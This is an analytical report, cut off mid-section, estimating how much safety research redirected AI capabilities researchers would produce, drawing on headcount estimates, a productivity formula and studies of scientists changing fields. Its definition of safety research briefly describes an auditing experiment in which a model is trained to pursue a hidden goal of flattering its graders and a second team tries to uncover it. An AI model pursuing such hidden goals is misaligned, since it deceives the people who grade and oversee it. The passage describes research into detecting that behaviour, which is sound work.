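# How much safety research would redirected AI capabilities researchers produce?

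## What is being asked, and the quantities an answer needs

AI companies employ many more people to make their systems capable than to make them safe. Some proposals would change that balance by expanding safety teams, transferring staff within companies, or pausing AI development, which would free thousands of specialists for other work. These proposals often assume that people who now make AI systems more capable could make them safer instead. The question is how much safety research they would produce compared with researchers already in the field. Nobody has measured this directly, so an answer must rely on indirect evidence, such as studies of scientists who change research topics and the short history of AI safety research.

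The question concerns only safety output. Taking people off capabilities work would presumably also slow that work, which many supporters of a pause see as the main benefit. That benefit might justify moving even a researcher who then produces nothing, but it depends on separate evidence and the estimate excludes it.

### Capabilities research and safety research

Capabilities research is work whose main aim is to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Much of it now concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, describe openings at the AI company Anthropic on a team that builds environments where models practise such tasks, and on another that makes very realistic settings for long tasks.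 A researcher on such a team might build a simulated office, with email and spreadsheets, and a program that checks whether the model closed the accounts correctly. The work would succeed if models trained in that office got better at doing accounts.

Safety research is technical work whose main aim is to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. Its largest part, alignment, deals with giving systems the goals and habits that their developers intend. In one type of safety experiment, one team trains a model to pursue a hidden goal, such as flattering whoever grades its answers. A second team, which knows only that something is wrong, tries to find the goal by questioning the model, searching its training data or reading its internal activity. The experiment tests how well the detection tools work, but does not make the model more useful to customers.

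Reinforcement learning from human feedback serves both safety and capabilities. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training then pushes the main model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Safety researchers helped to develop the method as a way of teaching goals that nobody can write down as a formula. Companies adopted it because it turns a program that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. Sorting research by its main aim therefore leaves some work hard to classify, which affects the estimate. Someone who has spent years on human feedback may already know much of a safety researcher's job. But a company could also relabel the same work as safety and report a large transfer of staff without changing what anyone does.

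### Three ways for people to move

A redirected researcher is someone with a record in capabilities research who moves to safety research, by choice or by reassignment. An incumbent is a researcher who was already working on safety. How the two compare probably depends a good deal on why the redirected researcher moved.

Some capabilities researchers switch to safety by choice, a few at a time. They apply to a safety team or a nonprofit, usually because the subject worries or interests them, and the team picks the applicants it likes best. Whatever record exists of such switches comes mostly from these people, so it would be risky to assume that colleagues who never applied would do as well.

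A company can also reassign its own staff to safety research, perhaps hundreds within weeks. These people keep their computing power, code and colleagues, while someone who leaves for a nonprofit loses much of this. But the company chose them because they were available, and some may not want to do safety research.

A pause or a law could free thousands of people at once, across many companies. There is some political demand for this. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported that when Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on "recursive self-improvement", the use of AI systems to build more powerful ones autonomously. A ban of that kind might idle only part of the research staff, whereas a general pause would idle most of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's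 stock-market filing as saying that it will slow down only if the whole industry does, so either measure would probably take effect everywhere at once or not at all. The people freed would not necessarily move to safety research, since a law against large training runs does not require them to.

### How many people there are

The standard count of the safety field comes from Stephen McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. The unit is the FTE, or full-time equivalent, one person's full working time. McAleese estimated about 300 FTEs in technical safety research in 2022 and, by September 2025, 604 at 67 active organisations. (Another 500 or so worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical matters.)

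McAleese listed every organisation he could find, looked at its team page, its staff on LinkedIn and its publications, and made what he called "an intuitive guess". The UK government's AI Security Institute has the largest entry, at 50, followed by Anthropic at 40, the testing organisation METR at 31 and Google DeepMind at 30. OpenAI has 15. More than half of the organisations have five people or fewer, which matters because a large number of newcomers would need supervision.

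This count misses people who do safety research outside specialised teams. McAleese counted company teams only if they work on technical safety full-time, and acknowledged that many other staff may work on it some of the time. Only one group in mainland China appears on the technical list. The list also overcounts somewhat, since it includes MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, and presumably not all of its 20 FTEs do research themselves. Still, the omissions look larger. One reader put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another noticed that the new estimates for past years were consistently higher than the old ones, and took this as a sign that earlier counts had missed people. That reader inferred that the true current figure was 50 to 100% higher, which would put the 2025 total at 900 to 1,200. But part of the upward revision comes from the new model assigning each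 organisation its present staff for every year since its founding.

The closest thing to a count of safety staff for 2026 comes from a Bloomberg opinion column, Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, and covers four companies. Olson wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, a second-hand summary by Mentat, reports her tally as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, with roughly 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

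The estimates of 200 and McAleese's 15 were made only six months apart, so they most likely count different jobs. As Mentat points out, the tally does not define a safety role, so it may include people who moderate content or write policy. If all 373 did technical safety research, substituting that number for McAleese's 85 at the same companies would raise his total to about 890. If instead his own figure grew at 21% a year, the rate he fitted to the field's history, it would reach about 770 by the end of 2026, or double that if the sceptical reader's upper figure is right. About 1,000 incumbents is a reasonable working number, and anything from 750 to 1,500 would be defensible.

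Capabilities researchers are harder to count because the public figures cover all staff. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Many of them sell software, run offices or maintain servers. Epoch AI, a research group that collects company data, also warns that totals are not directly comparable between companies. OpenAI's count includes support staff, but DeepMind's may leave out Google employees in similar roles.

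Job advertisements give a hint of the share of staff who do research. In March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. The newsletter *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* put the share at 36% for DeepMind, which leaves most selling to Google. Openings are a poor guide to existing staff because Anthropic and OpenAI were hiring salespeople very fast at the time, which made research a smaller share of their openings than of their existing staff.

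If 10 to 36% of the 11,000 employees in Olson's tally did research, that makes 1,100 to 4,000 researchers, including those working on safety. This range is a guess based on a second-hand number. It is probably also out of date, because Anthropic has kept growing and *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates that OpenAI's staff doubles each year. It also leaves out Meta, the Chinese developers and the universities. But it is good enough to show the rough scale of the problem. A pause could bring one to four newcomers into the safety field for every existing safety researcher, while individual switching adds at most a few per cent a year.

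### What counts as output

Papers are the easiest output to count, but counting them gives a small variation on a known test the same weight as the discovery that the test does not work, and it misses research that companies don't publish. Citations roughly separate important papers from unimportant ones, but they arrive years late and measure the attention of other researchers. A safety paper can collect thousands of citations because its method happened to make chatbots more popular. And when a field doubles in size, twice as many people can cite each paper, even if the papers are no better.

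Adoption, meaning whether a developer put the method into a system that people use, is a more relevant measure. But developers choose methods partly by price and convenience, and they may not disclose what runs inside their products. A count of adopted methods would also leave out negative results, such as a demonstration that a popular monitoring technique misses things, and some of the most useful safety results are of this kind.

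Safety research is ultimately meant to lower the chance that AI systems cause serious harm, but no one can observe that reduction. If a catastrophe doesn't happen, nobody can tell which paper prevented it, and experts disagree about how large the risk was to begin with.

Comparing newcomers with incumbents avoids part of this difficulty, because errors that affect both groups equally cancel out. If companies withhold half of everyone's results, for example, the ratio between the groups stays the same. Citations can still overstate newcomers' relative contribution, because a well-known capabilities researcher may attract them through reputation alone, or may drift towards safety topics that mainstream machine learning already finds interesting. The quantity to estimate is therefore risk reduction, and papers and citations are only proxies for it.

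### The accounting

A short formula keeps the pieces apart:

Safety output relative to before = ((L + N(q − c)) / L)^λ

Here q, the relative output, is what one redirected researcher adds as a fraction of what an average incumbent produces. It is itself a product:

q = s × p × a × r

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | Number of incumbents |
| N | Number of newcomers whom the redirection is meant to move |
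| c | Incumbent time that each newcomer uses up, as a fraction of one full-time person |
| λ | Crowding exponent: the power to which research labour is raised to give output |
| s | Share of newcomers who actually move and stay |
| p | Lasting proficiency of those who stay, once they have learned the field, where 1 is an average incumbent |
| a | Fraction of that lasting level that they have reached so far |
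| r | Share of their work that bears on safety, relative to incumbents |

The formula is a simplification for this question and does not come from a published model. A related unit, the quality-adjusted research year, is a year of research weighted by who does it and how relevant the topic is.

Of the four factors in q, only p can plausibly be far above 1, because a newcomer who knows how to run very large experiments might achieve more than the average incumbent after a year or two. The factor a starts near zero and rises towards 1 as people learn, so q depends on when it is measured. The factor r accounts for relabelling, so someone with a new job title who still spends half the week on the old project has an r of about 0.5. The quantity c covers the supervision, interviews, code review and answers to questions that newcomers require, averaged over all N newcomers, including those who soon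 leave.

As an invented example, suppose a company reassigns 500 people into a field of 1,000. Seven in ten move and stay, their lasting proficiency is 0.9, they are halfway to reaching it, and 80% of their work bears on safety. Although no factor is below 0.5, q is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 0.25. If each newcomer also takes up a tenth of an incumbent's time, the 500 people add as much labour as 76 incumbents, an increase of 7.6%.

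The exponent λ then reduces the gain, because when λ is below 1, doubling the labour less than doubles the output. With λ at 0.5, again only for illustration, output rises by 3.7%. Using a fixed exponent means assuming that every doubling of researchers raises output by the same proportion. The economist Philip Trammell disputes this assumption in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

The result depends heavily on how long the newcomers have been in the field. Once the same newcomers have finished learning and need no more supervision, q is 0.5, c is zero, and output is about 12% higher than before they arrived. In the first weeks, output can fall instead. If a is 0.1, q is only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 lost to supervising each newcomer, so the field produces less safety research than if nobody had come. The field breaks even when q equals c, whatever the values of L, N and λ.

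The formula holds only while N × c is below L, because incumbents cannot give more time than they have. If each newcomer needed 0.4 of an incumbent's time, 2,500 newcomers would use up all the time of 1,000 incumbents, and a pause could free more than 2,500 people. In practice, incumbents would refuse to take on more newcomers long before that point. The remaining newcomers would either wait or teach themselves, which would also change a and p.

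That dependence is the main weakness of multiplying the factors as if they were independent. The people most willing to move may also be the quickest to learn, in which case those who stay will be better than the average newcomer. The formula also relies on averages, but if a handful of researchers produce most of the valuable work, who moves matters more than how many. Finally, the formula omits computing power. A company that transfers 500 people and no computers will gain less safety research than the formula predicts, and a pause that leaves large data centres idle might help safety research more by freeing computers than by freeing staff.

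## Who would move, and what it takes to move them

How many capabilities researchers would move depends on how willing scientists are to change subject, and the best evidence on that comes from medicine. Kyle Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied what it takes to draw biomedical scientists towards topics a funding agency wants, and found that even small changes of direction were very expensive.

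### The price of a small change of direction

The US National Institutes of Health, which funds much of the country's medical research, runs two kinds of grant competition. In open competitions, scientists propose whatever they like, while in targeted ones the agency publishes a call for work on a topic and sets money aside for it. Agency staff told Myers that they write these calls largely to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency had no active grants. The calls therefore tend to be for work that scientists were not already choosing to do, which makes them a fair analogy for asking AI researchers to work on safety.

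Myers looked at about 140,000 scientists who could have applied to these calls. The calls date from 2002 to 2009, according to Dinerstein (2019) in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* Myers compared the text of the call with the abstracts of each scientist's earlier papers, using the National Library of Medicine's method for finding related articles. Two texts get a high score if both focus on topics that few other texts mention, so a shared interest in dengue fever raises the score far more than a shared interest in cells.

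Only five or six of every 10,000 possible pairings of a scientist with a call led to an application. Allowing for how many rivals a scientist would expect, Myers estimated that offering one standard deviation (a common measure of how much a quantity varies) more money added about four applications per 10,000 pairings, while one standard deviation more similarity added 17 or 18. When he scored similarity in other ways, a standard deviation of similarity still mattered three to nine times as much as a standard deviation of money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity matters about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

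Comparing the two effects shows that scientists needed a fourfold increase in expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their past work. That is a fairly small move. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be very close to that work, and a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about one standard deviation further away. The 2018 draft also gave the price as an extra $1 million a year, according to Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*. The abstract of the published version gives no dollar amount, so the fourfold ratio is the figure to use.

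The agency's targeted awards were roughly 8 to 22% larger than comparable open ones, nowhere near four times as large, presumably because most applicants already worked close to the topic.

The fourfold ratio can't be applied directly to AI. The money in Myers's study pays for research, including laboratory machines that often cost more than $100,000 each, so its nearest equivalent in AI is computing power, not salary. No one has measured the distance between capabilities and safety research on the study's scale, either. Someone who works on human feedback may be less than one standard deviation away from a safety project, while someone who makes training run faster on new chips may be several away. Still, AI researchers are probably also much less willing to move to more distant topics, and extra money probably does little to offset that. If so, an offer of safety funding would mostly attract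 people whose work already resembles safety research.

Myers concluded that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost of targeted research. In the raw averages, applicants to targeted and open competitions had published almost the same number of papers as first or last author before they applied (17.3 and 17.5), but afterwards the targeted applicants published 10.3 and the others 9.0. A count of earlier papers therefore did not reveal whatever made the targeted applicants more productive, which is a problem for a company that wants to choose people for transfer by their record. The gain was also in the number of papers, and winning a targeted grant did not clearly do more than winning an open one to get a scientist into more influential journals. All these scientists chose to apply, so the result is encouraging about volunteers but has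 little bearing on people whom a company reassigns.

### What AI researchers would give up

An academic who changes topic usually keeps the same salary, but an AI researcher who leaves a company for a nonprofit or a government institute may lose most of their pay.

*Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent an average of $106,920 a month on each employee in the third quarter of 2026, or nearly $1.3 million a year. That average covers all staff, so researchers may well cost more. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports an average salary of about £794,000 for the subsidiary's 110 employees, with share awards making up most of the rest of the £2.3 million. A fund would need about $1.3 billion a year to match the pay of 1,000 people at Anthropic's average. Most safety organisations have only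 a handful of staff and could not pay anything close to that.

The best-known researchers cost far more. Meta offered packages worth as much as $300 million over four years to staff a new laboratory in 2025, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, and its offers included compensation for shares that people would forfeit by leaving their old employer. These offers were for much the same work the researchers were already doing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that Meta had offered some of his employees $100 million and that nobody of significance had accepted, Fortune (2025) reported. Altman had an obvious interest in saying so, and Meta did hire people from its rivals. But high pay was not always enough to keep them. Kabir mentions a researcher who reportedly joined Meta for more than $1 billion and left after a year.

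Pay is probably a smaller barrier than it looks from these figures. Someone who has already earned several million dollars can afford a lower salary, and Anthropic's stock-market listing will let many of its employees sell shares. A pause would also reduce what people give up by moving. If no company may train larger models, nobody will pay $300 million for a person who knows how to do it, and the alternative to safety research becomes an ordinary job in software or finance.

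### What reassignment changes

A company that reassigns its own staff avoids nearly all of this. It does not need to persuade anyone to apply. The researchers keep their salaries and shares, and their computing power takes the place of Myers's larger grants. Dinerstein points out that scientists in the private sector already work on what their employers choose, so a new assignment is normal for them but not for a professor.

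But the application process did select people who wanted to do the work and were close enough to the field to do it well. A company that reassigns researchers without that process will get some who have been meaning to switch for years and others who think the dangers of AI are exaggerated. The skeptics may spend their time on whichever safety project looks most like their old one, or look for another job, which they can find quickly as long as rival companies are still hiring for capabilities work. An industry-wide pause would end that hiring, but it would also remove the employer's reason to keep paying them.

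The choice of whom to transfer matters a great deal, because a small share of researchers produces much of a field's output. Research funding gives a rough idea of how small. Nintil's *Fund people, not projects IV*, citing a 2017 study by Peifer, reports that the best-funded 1% of lead scientists receive 11% of research funding, the top 10% receive 40% and the top 20% receive 56%. Suppose a company has 100 capabilities researchers whose abilities follow the same pattern, and it transfers ten. The ten best would take 40% of the company's research ability with them, while ten typical researchers from the bottom 80 would take 5.5%.

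Funding is an imperfect measure of output. Some projects cost more than others, and a scientist with four times the money may not produce four times the results. Funders also misjudge people. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, estimated how much more researchers would produce if the same budget were divided differently. Matching that gain under the existing division would require budgets to grow by roughly 40%. They also found that the gap between the resources researchers have and the best amount is often large and hard to predict. AI companies screen heavily when hiring, which may make differences within a team smaller than in a whole academic field. Even if the true ratio is two or three instead of seven, it would still outweigh most of the other uncertainties about p.

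Companies would probably not send their best people. A manager who has to give up two researchers will rarely name the two the next model depends on. The exception is a company whose leaders want the safety work to succeed and are willing to delay a product for it. A pause would help, since managers have less reason to keep anyone when the project has stopped.

### Ability and commitment

A capabilities researcher chosen at random might well be more able than the average current safety researcher. The leading companies can afford to hire almost anyone, and they choose from a much larger pool of applicants than a small nonprofit does. Their staff also have experience with the largest models, which few people outside have trained. This advantage should be smallest over safety researchers at the same companies, who passed similar interviews and presumably earn similar pay. Since those researchers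 are a large part of the field, the average difference in ability is probably modest.

Incumbents are likely to be more committed. People who joined the field while it was still very small mostly did so because they thought the problem important. Commitment has practical effects. Capabilities work usually comes with a score that rises when things go well, whereas a safety researcher may spend months looking for a fault in a model without knowing whether there is one. Somebody also has to be willing to report a fault that delays a launch. A person who does not much care about the result is more likely to stop early, or to drift towards questions that would have interested their old team. (In the formula, that kind of drift lowers r as well as p.)

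Researchers who choose to switch tend to be both able and motivated, because a safety team has judged their ability and they have given something up to move. But there are few such people, and the most enthusiastic have had years to apply. Later volunteers may be less keen on average, unless a lack of jobs or the loss of pay held them back.

### How many stay

No study has followed capabilities researchers after they moved to safety. The nearest evidence is about people who entered the field through MATS, a training programme. In MATS's analysis of its alumni, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on methods for controlling AI systems, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only 1.4% were working or interning on capabilities. So 78% were still in the field, or about half without the independent researchers, some of whom may have been between jobs.

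Later career data from the programme show eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job, compared with the 35 to one that the earlier figures imply. The two sets of figures may not count the same jobs, but it would not be surprising if more alumni left safety over time, since companies pay so much for the skills that safety researchers acquire. MATS alumni applied to a safety programme, so they should be more committed to safety work than people whom a company reassigned. But many were at the start of their careers and had no job to go to afterwards, whereas an experienced researcher who joins a safety team already has one.

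Many biomedical scientists who changed direction to win targeted grants returned to their main interests once the award ended, according to Dinerstein, whose account follows the 2018 draft of Myers's paper. Reassigned AI researchers might also return to capabilities work when a deadline approaches or a pause ends, especially if they expect it to remain the better route to promotion.

The ranges below are judgements based on this evidence. Column s gives the share of intended newcomers who would still be doing safety research after two years. Column p gives a multiplier, where 1 is a capabilities researcher chosen at random. It does not show how that researcher would compare with someone already doing safety research.

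| Route | s | Effect of selection on p |
|---|---|---|
| Switching by choice | 0.7–0.9 | 1.0–1.3 |
| Reassignment within a company | 0.5–0.8 | 0.6–1.0 |
| Pause, with people free to choose their next job | 0.1–0.4 | 0.9–1.2 |

The figure for a pause is the least certain, because nothing comparable has happened. It rests on the assumptions that somebody funds enough safety research jobs and that most of the researchers freed by the pause would still prefer to work on products, take a job elsewhere or wait for the pause to end. If companies kept these researchers on the payroll and assigned them to safety research, s would be closer to the range for reassignment, and the selection effect would probably be slightly negative.

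Selection therefore raises p for volunteers and lowers it for reassigned staff. It also offsets increases in s, because pressing more people to move brings in people less willing and less suited to the work. At the midpoints of these ranges, s multiplied by the selection effect is about 0.9 for people who switch by choice, 0.5 for reassigned staff and 0.26 for people freed by a pause. A company could improve on the 0.5 by asking for volunteers before it assigns anyone, and by not letting managers decide whom to release.

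## How much research quality falls when scientists change direction

Even able and willing researchers may do worse work in a new subject than in their old one. The largest measurement of this loss is in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), which compared tens of millions of papers with their authors' earlier work. The further a paper departed from that work, the less likely it was to become highly cited, a fall in impact that the study calls the pivot penalty. Many of the same results had appeared in a 2024 working paper, *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*.

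### Measuring a change of direction

Hill and colleagues inferred a paper's subject from the journals in its reference list. For each author, they counted how often each journal appeared in the references of everything the author had published in the previous three years. They then made the same count for the new paper. If u is the list of counts for the earlier work and v the list for the new paper, then

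Pivot size = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The fraction is called the cosine similarity. Its numerator is the product of the two counts for each journal, summed over all journals. Its denominator is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Pivot size is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if it cites none of them.

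As an invented example, suppose a researcher's past references are split 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 over three journals. A new paper gives these journals 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 of its references, and the remaining 0.3 goes to a journal the researcher has never cited. Multiplying the two shares for each journal and adding the products gives 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.28. The lengths of the two vectors are √0.38, or about 0.62, and √0.30, or about 0.55. Dividing 0.28 by the product of the lengths gives a similarity of about 0.83. The pivot size is therefore about 0.17, which is small even though nearly a third of the references go to a new journal.

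Real pivots are usually much larger. Among papers from 2020 on subjects other than COVID-19, the median pivot size was 0.60. The supplement to the Nature paper gives three examples of scientists who wrote about the new coronavirus that year. One had already worked on a related coronavirus in camels and scored 0.18. Another moved from HIV and influenza vaccines to a COVID vaccine and scored 0.51. The third went from modelling urban crime to forecasting the epidemic and scored 0.95.

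The main measure of impact is the hit rate, the share of papers that are among the 5% most cited in their field and year. The average hit rate is 5% by definition.

### The size of the penalty

Hill and colleagues sorted 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015 into 20 equal groups by pivot size. The share of papers that were hits fell steadily from 7.4% in the group with the smallest pivots to 2.2% in the group with the largest.

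Other citation measures show a similar pattern. Papers with the smallest pivots received about 30% more citations than the average for their field and year, and those with the largest received about 55% fewer. Papers with small pivots were also three to seven times as likely as papers with large ones to rank in the top 10%, 1% or 0.1% by citations. This doesn't support the argument sometimes made that outsiders do worse on average but make up for it with an occasional breakthrough.

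Part of the gap could arise because weaker scientists change direction more often. To remove this effect, Hill and colleagues compared each researcher's papers with one another. The papers closest to a person's earlier work were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits than the rest of that person's work, and the most distant were 1.8 points less likely. This comparison reduces the gap from 5.2 points to 3.9, so about three quarters of it remains.

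The study also covers 1.8 million US patents, for which it measures pivots by technology class. The hit rate was 8.0% for patents close to the inventor's earlier work and 3.8% for the most distant ones. Among patents owned by listed companies, the most distant were worth an estimated 29% less than the closest, based on how the share price moved on the day the patent was issued. Company inventors often work on whatever management assigns to them, which Hill and colleagues suggest is one reason so many patents have either very small or very large pivots. Patents are therefore the study's closest match to a company reassigning its researchers, and the 29% loss in value is much smaller than the fall in the hit rate, which was more than half.

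The penalty appears in 93% of 154 scientific fields, and in 88% of them it has grown steeper over the past five decades. Averages over 1970 to 2015 therefore probably understate the penalty for someone who changes subject now. One explanation is the burden of knowledge, the growing amount people must learn before they can contribute to a field.

Counting only published papers also understates the fall in quality. Nearly all preprints (papers posted before a journal has accepted them) with the smallest pivots later appeared in a journal or similar outlet, but only two thirds of those with the largest pivots did within five years.

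### Reputation, age, teams and funding

A scientist who enters a new field is unknown there, so readers may overlook even a good paper. If so, part of the penalty would reflect a smaller audience rather than worse research. Hill and colleagues tested this by comparing papers that the same person published in the same journal. Moving from a pivot size of 0 to 1 lowered the chance of a hit by 4.1 percentage points across all of a person's papers, and by 3.1 points, about a quarter less, when the papers compared were also in the same journal.

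So reputation may account for up to a quarter of the penalty. The share could be smaller, because journals select papers partly by quality. If a scientist's weaker papers go to weaker journals, comparing papers within one journal hides some of the real difference in quality.

The penalty hardly depends on career length. In the full sample for 2010, each additional year of a career made it only about 1.6% steeper. Among scientists who had all published exactly five papers in the previous three years, the estimated penalty was largest for those just starting out, though the groups were too small for the difference to mean much. Papers with larger teams or new co-authors tended to have higher impact, but the penalty appeared with or without them, and with or without a grant. The study looked at the help scientists happened to have, not at programmes designed to retrain them, so some kind of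 help could still reduce the penalty.

The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, commissioned one review of the working paper. Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that the reviewer praised the data and the breadth of the findings but thought the benefits of pivoting "under-explored". The reviewer also raised the timing of rewards, changes in what journals prefer, and the use of journals instead of fields to measure pivots. Hill and colleagues address two of these concerns fairly well in the supplement. The penalty was similar when they counted citations over two, five or ten years, so it does not seem to come from slow recognition, at least within a decade. It also remained when they replaced some 40,000 journals with 154 fields. The concern about benefits is harder to answer, because a scientist who brings a useful method into a new field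 may help many others there, and citations to the scientist's own paper capture only some of that.

### When events force the change

Most scientists choose when to change direction, and presumably do so when they see a good opportunity. People reassigned by a company or displaced by a law do not have that choice. Hill and colleagues found a comparable case in retractions, where a journal withdraws a paper because its results are unreliable.

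The study identified scientists who had cited one of 13,455 retracted papers before its retraction but had not helped write it. Through no fault of their own, these scientists had lost part of the basis for their research. The comparison group had cited other papers from the same journal and year and had published at a similar rate. After the retraction, scientists who had cited the paper more than once increased their average pivot size by 0.037 relative to the comparison group, and their hit rate fell by 0.7 points.

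Dividing the second number by the first gives a fall of 19 points for a full pivot from 0 to 1. The fall is 16 points for the larger group who had cited the paper at least once. Both falls are three to five times as large as the ordinary penalty of 4 to 5 points within one person's work.

The division assumes that a retraction harms later work only by making people change direction. If that were true, the result would be very bad news for reassignment. But a retraction may also waste months of their work, or make other scientists less interested in the whole area, including the work of those who stay. In a smaller test in psychology, Hill and colleagues followed 843 researchers who had relied on findings that a 2015 replication project failed to reproduce. Their pivot size rose by 0.014 and their hit rate fell by 1.5 points. The same method gives a fall of about 112 points for a full pivot,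 which is impossible. That estimate is very uncertain, but it suggests that pivoting was not the only thing that hurt these researchers. The retraction study is good evidence that people pushed out of a subject do worse, but much weaker evidence of how much worse they do.

COVID-19 instead drew scientists to a new subject. In 2020 they published about 95,500 papers on it, with a median pivot size of 0.82. These papers were too new to have many citations, so Hill and colleagues scored each one by how often its journal had published highly cited papers. Demand for the subject raised the impact of COVID papers, but the large pivots cancelled most of the gain.

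The shift to COVID research is probably the closest precedent for a crash programme in AI safety, since thousands of researchers moved at once to a problem widely seen as urgent. In more than 80% of fields, those who moved had been publishing for longer and had more impact with their earlier work than colleagues who didn't. Their teams were 28% larger than usual for their fields and included many new collaborators. Even so, researchers whose previous work was further from COVID did worse than those whose work was closer.

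The penalty was less consistent for COVID work, however, appearing in about 60% of fields, compared with nearly 90% for other papers from the same year. Some of those fields had only a few dozen COVID papers, so chance explains part of the difference, but established researchers may also have less of a lead in a subject that is new to everyone. The data end in 2020, when scientists who had switched to COVID had been working on it for less than a year.

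### Evidence that moving can pay

Yu, Szymanski and Jia (2021), in *Become a better you*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They studied 14,726 physicists who had each published at least 16 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society. They sorted the papers into 67 topics and measured how much each physicist's topics changed between the first eight papers and the last eight, again using one minus the cosine similarity. The more a physicist's topics had changed, the more likely the later papers were to attract more citations than the earlier ones. Physicists who changed topic did not publish more slowly than those who stayed. The citation result held after they adjusted citations for each field's average, so moving to a more fashionable field did not explain it.

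The two studies can both be right, because they measure different things. Hill and colleagues measure how far each paper departs from its author's previous three years of work. Suppose a physicist moves from magnets to networks and writes eight papers on networks over six years. The first paper or two count as large pivots and lower the average for such papers. By the eighth, the physicist's previous three years of work are all on networks, so the paper counts as a small pivot. Yu and colleagues average all eight, so they include the work done after the physicist has learned the new field. They also found that large changes over a career tended to be gradual, which gives people time to learn.

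Two other differences make the physicists look better than they should. The study leaves out those who moved and then published too little, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. It also compares people with their own past, and a physicist whose early papers attracted little notice has more reason to leave and more room to improve. The study therefore shows that many people do well after changing direction, but not that a typical person would gain from it.

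Machine learning went through a large change of direction after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) followed more than 5,000 scientists who had been active at the top machine learning venues in the decade before. Those who stayed close to their earlier work later published more papers, but the papers had less impact. Impact per author kept rising the further scientists moved from their earlier work. Previously successful scientists and members of established teams adapted more slowly.

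This evidence comes from AI researchers, so it deserves some weight against the averages for all of science. But those who moved were following their whole field towards a method that worked much better than the old ones, whereas someone who goes from capabilities to safety research today leaves the part of AI with the most money and people for a smaller one. The result would apply best to safety research if that field were changing so fast that incumbents' knowledge soon went out of date. This is partly true, because each generation of models makes some older safety work obsolete. The finding that successful scientists were slow to adapt is less encouraging, because a safety programme would most like to recruit a company's best capabilities researchers.

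Other research supports the idea that the loss comes from inexperience and fades over time. Alnor (2026), in *Specialisation and experience of research teams*, describes a study in which the computer scientists with the most impact worked on varied topics over their careers but on only one or two fields at a time. Alnor's own analysis of nearly a million biomedical papers separates specialisation from experience. A professor with 25 papers on heart transplants and 25 on other subjects is less specialised than a junior colleague with five papers, all on heart transplants, but has far more experience of the topic. Experience was much more strongly associated with high citations than specialisation was. If that holds in AI, a long record in capabilities research does no harm in itself. Alnor also adds up the experience of everyone on a team, so a newcomer who joins several established safety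 researchers would be on an experienced team, while a new team of only transferred staff would have almost no experience.

People who change subject at the very start of their careers seem to lose time more than quality. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, analysed 171,347 applications for PhD places at a large American university. Nearly two in five applicants wanted to enter a different discipline from their last degree. An applicant making the average change of discipline was 5.3% less likely to be admitted than a similar applicant who stayed (0.8 percentage points on a base of 15%). Among those who enrolled, the same change went with a 10.7% lower rate of graduating at any given time. But students who had changed discipline had about as many publications and citations as other students, and were as likely to be among the top performers.

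Like safety researchers hired from outside, these students had passed a selection process. Xiang and colleagues warn that the true penalty is probably larger for people no committee has screened. They also matched students to publications by name and assumed that students with no match had published nothing, which could obscure a real difference. Still, the result fits a pattern in which the main effect of changing direction is lost time.

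### How well the penalty fits AI

The pivot measure works badly in AI because capabilities and safety researchers publish in the same places. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted safety papers at major conferences and found that 97.1% appeared at mainstream venues rather than specialist ones. A researcher who moves from building practice environments to detecting hidden goals could keep citing the same few conferences, and the formula would record a small pivot even though the two research topics have little in common.

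Two groups of researchers can also attend the same conferences and have little to do with each other. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics at twelve conferences. They found 83.1% homophily, meaning links within each group were far more common than links between them. Capabilities research is probably closer to safety than ethics is, at least in its methods, so this finding may not apply to capabilities and safety researchers.

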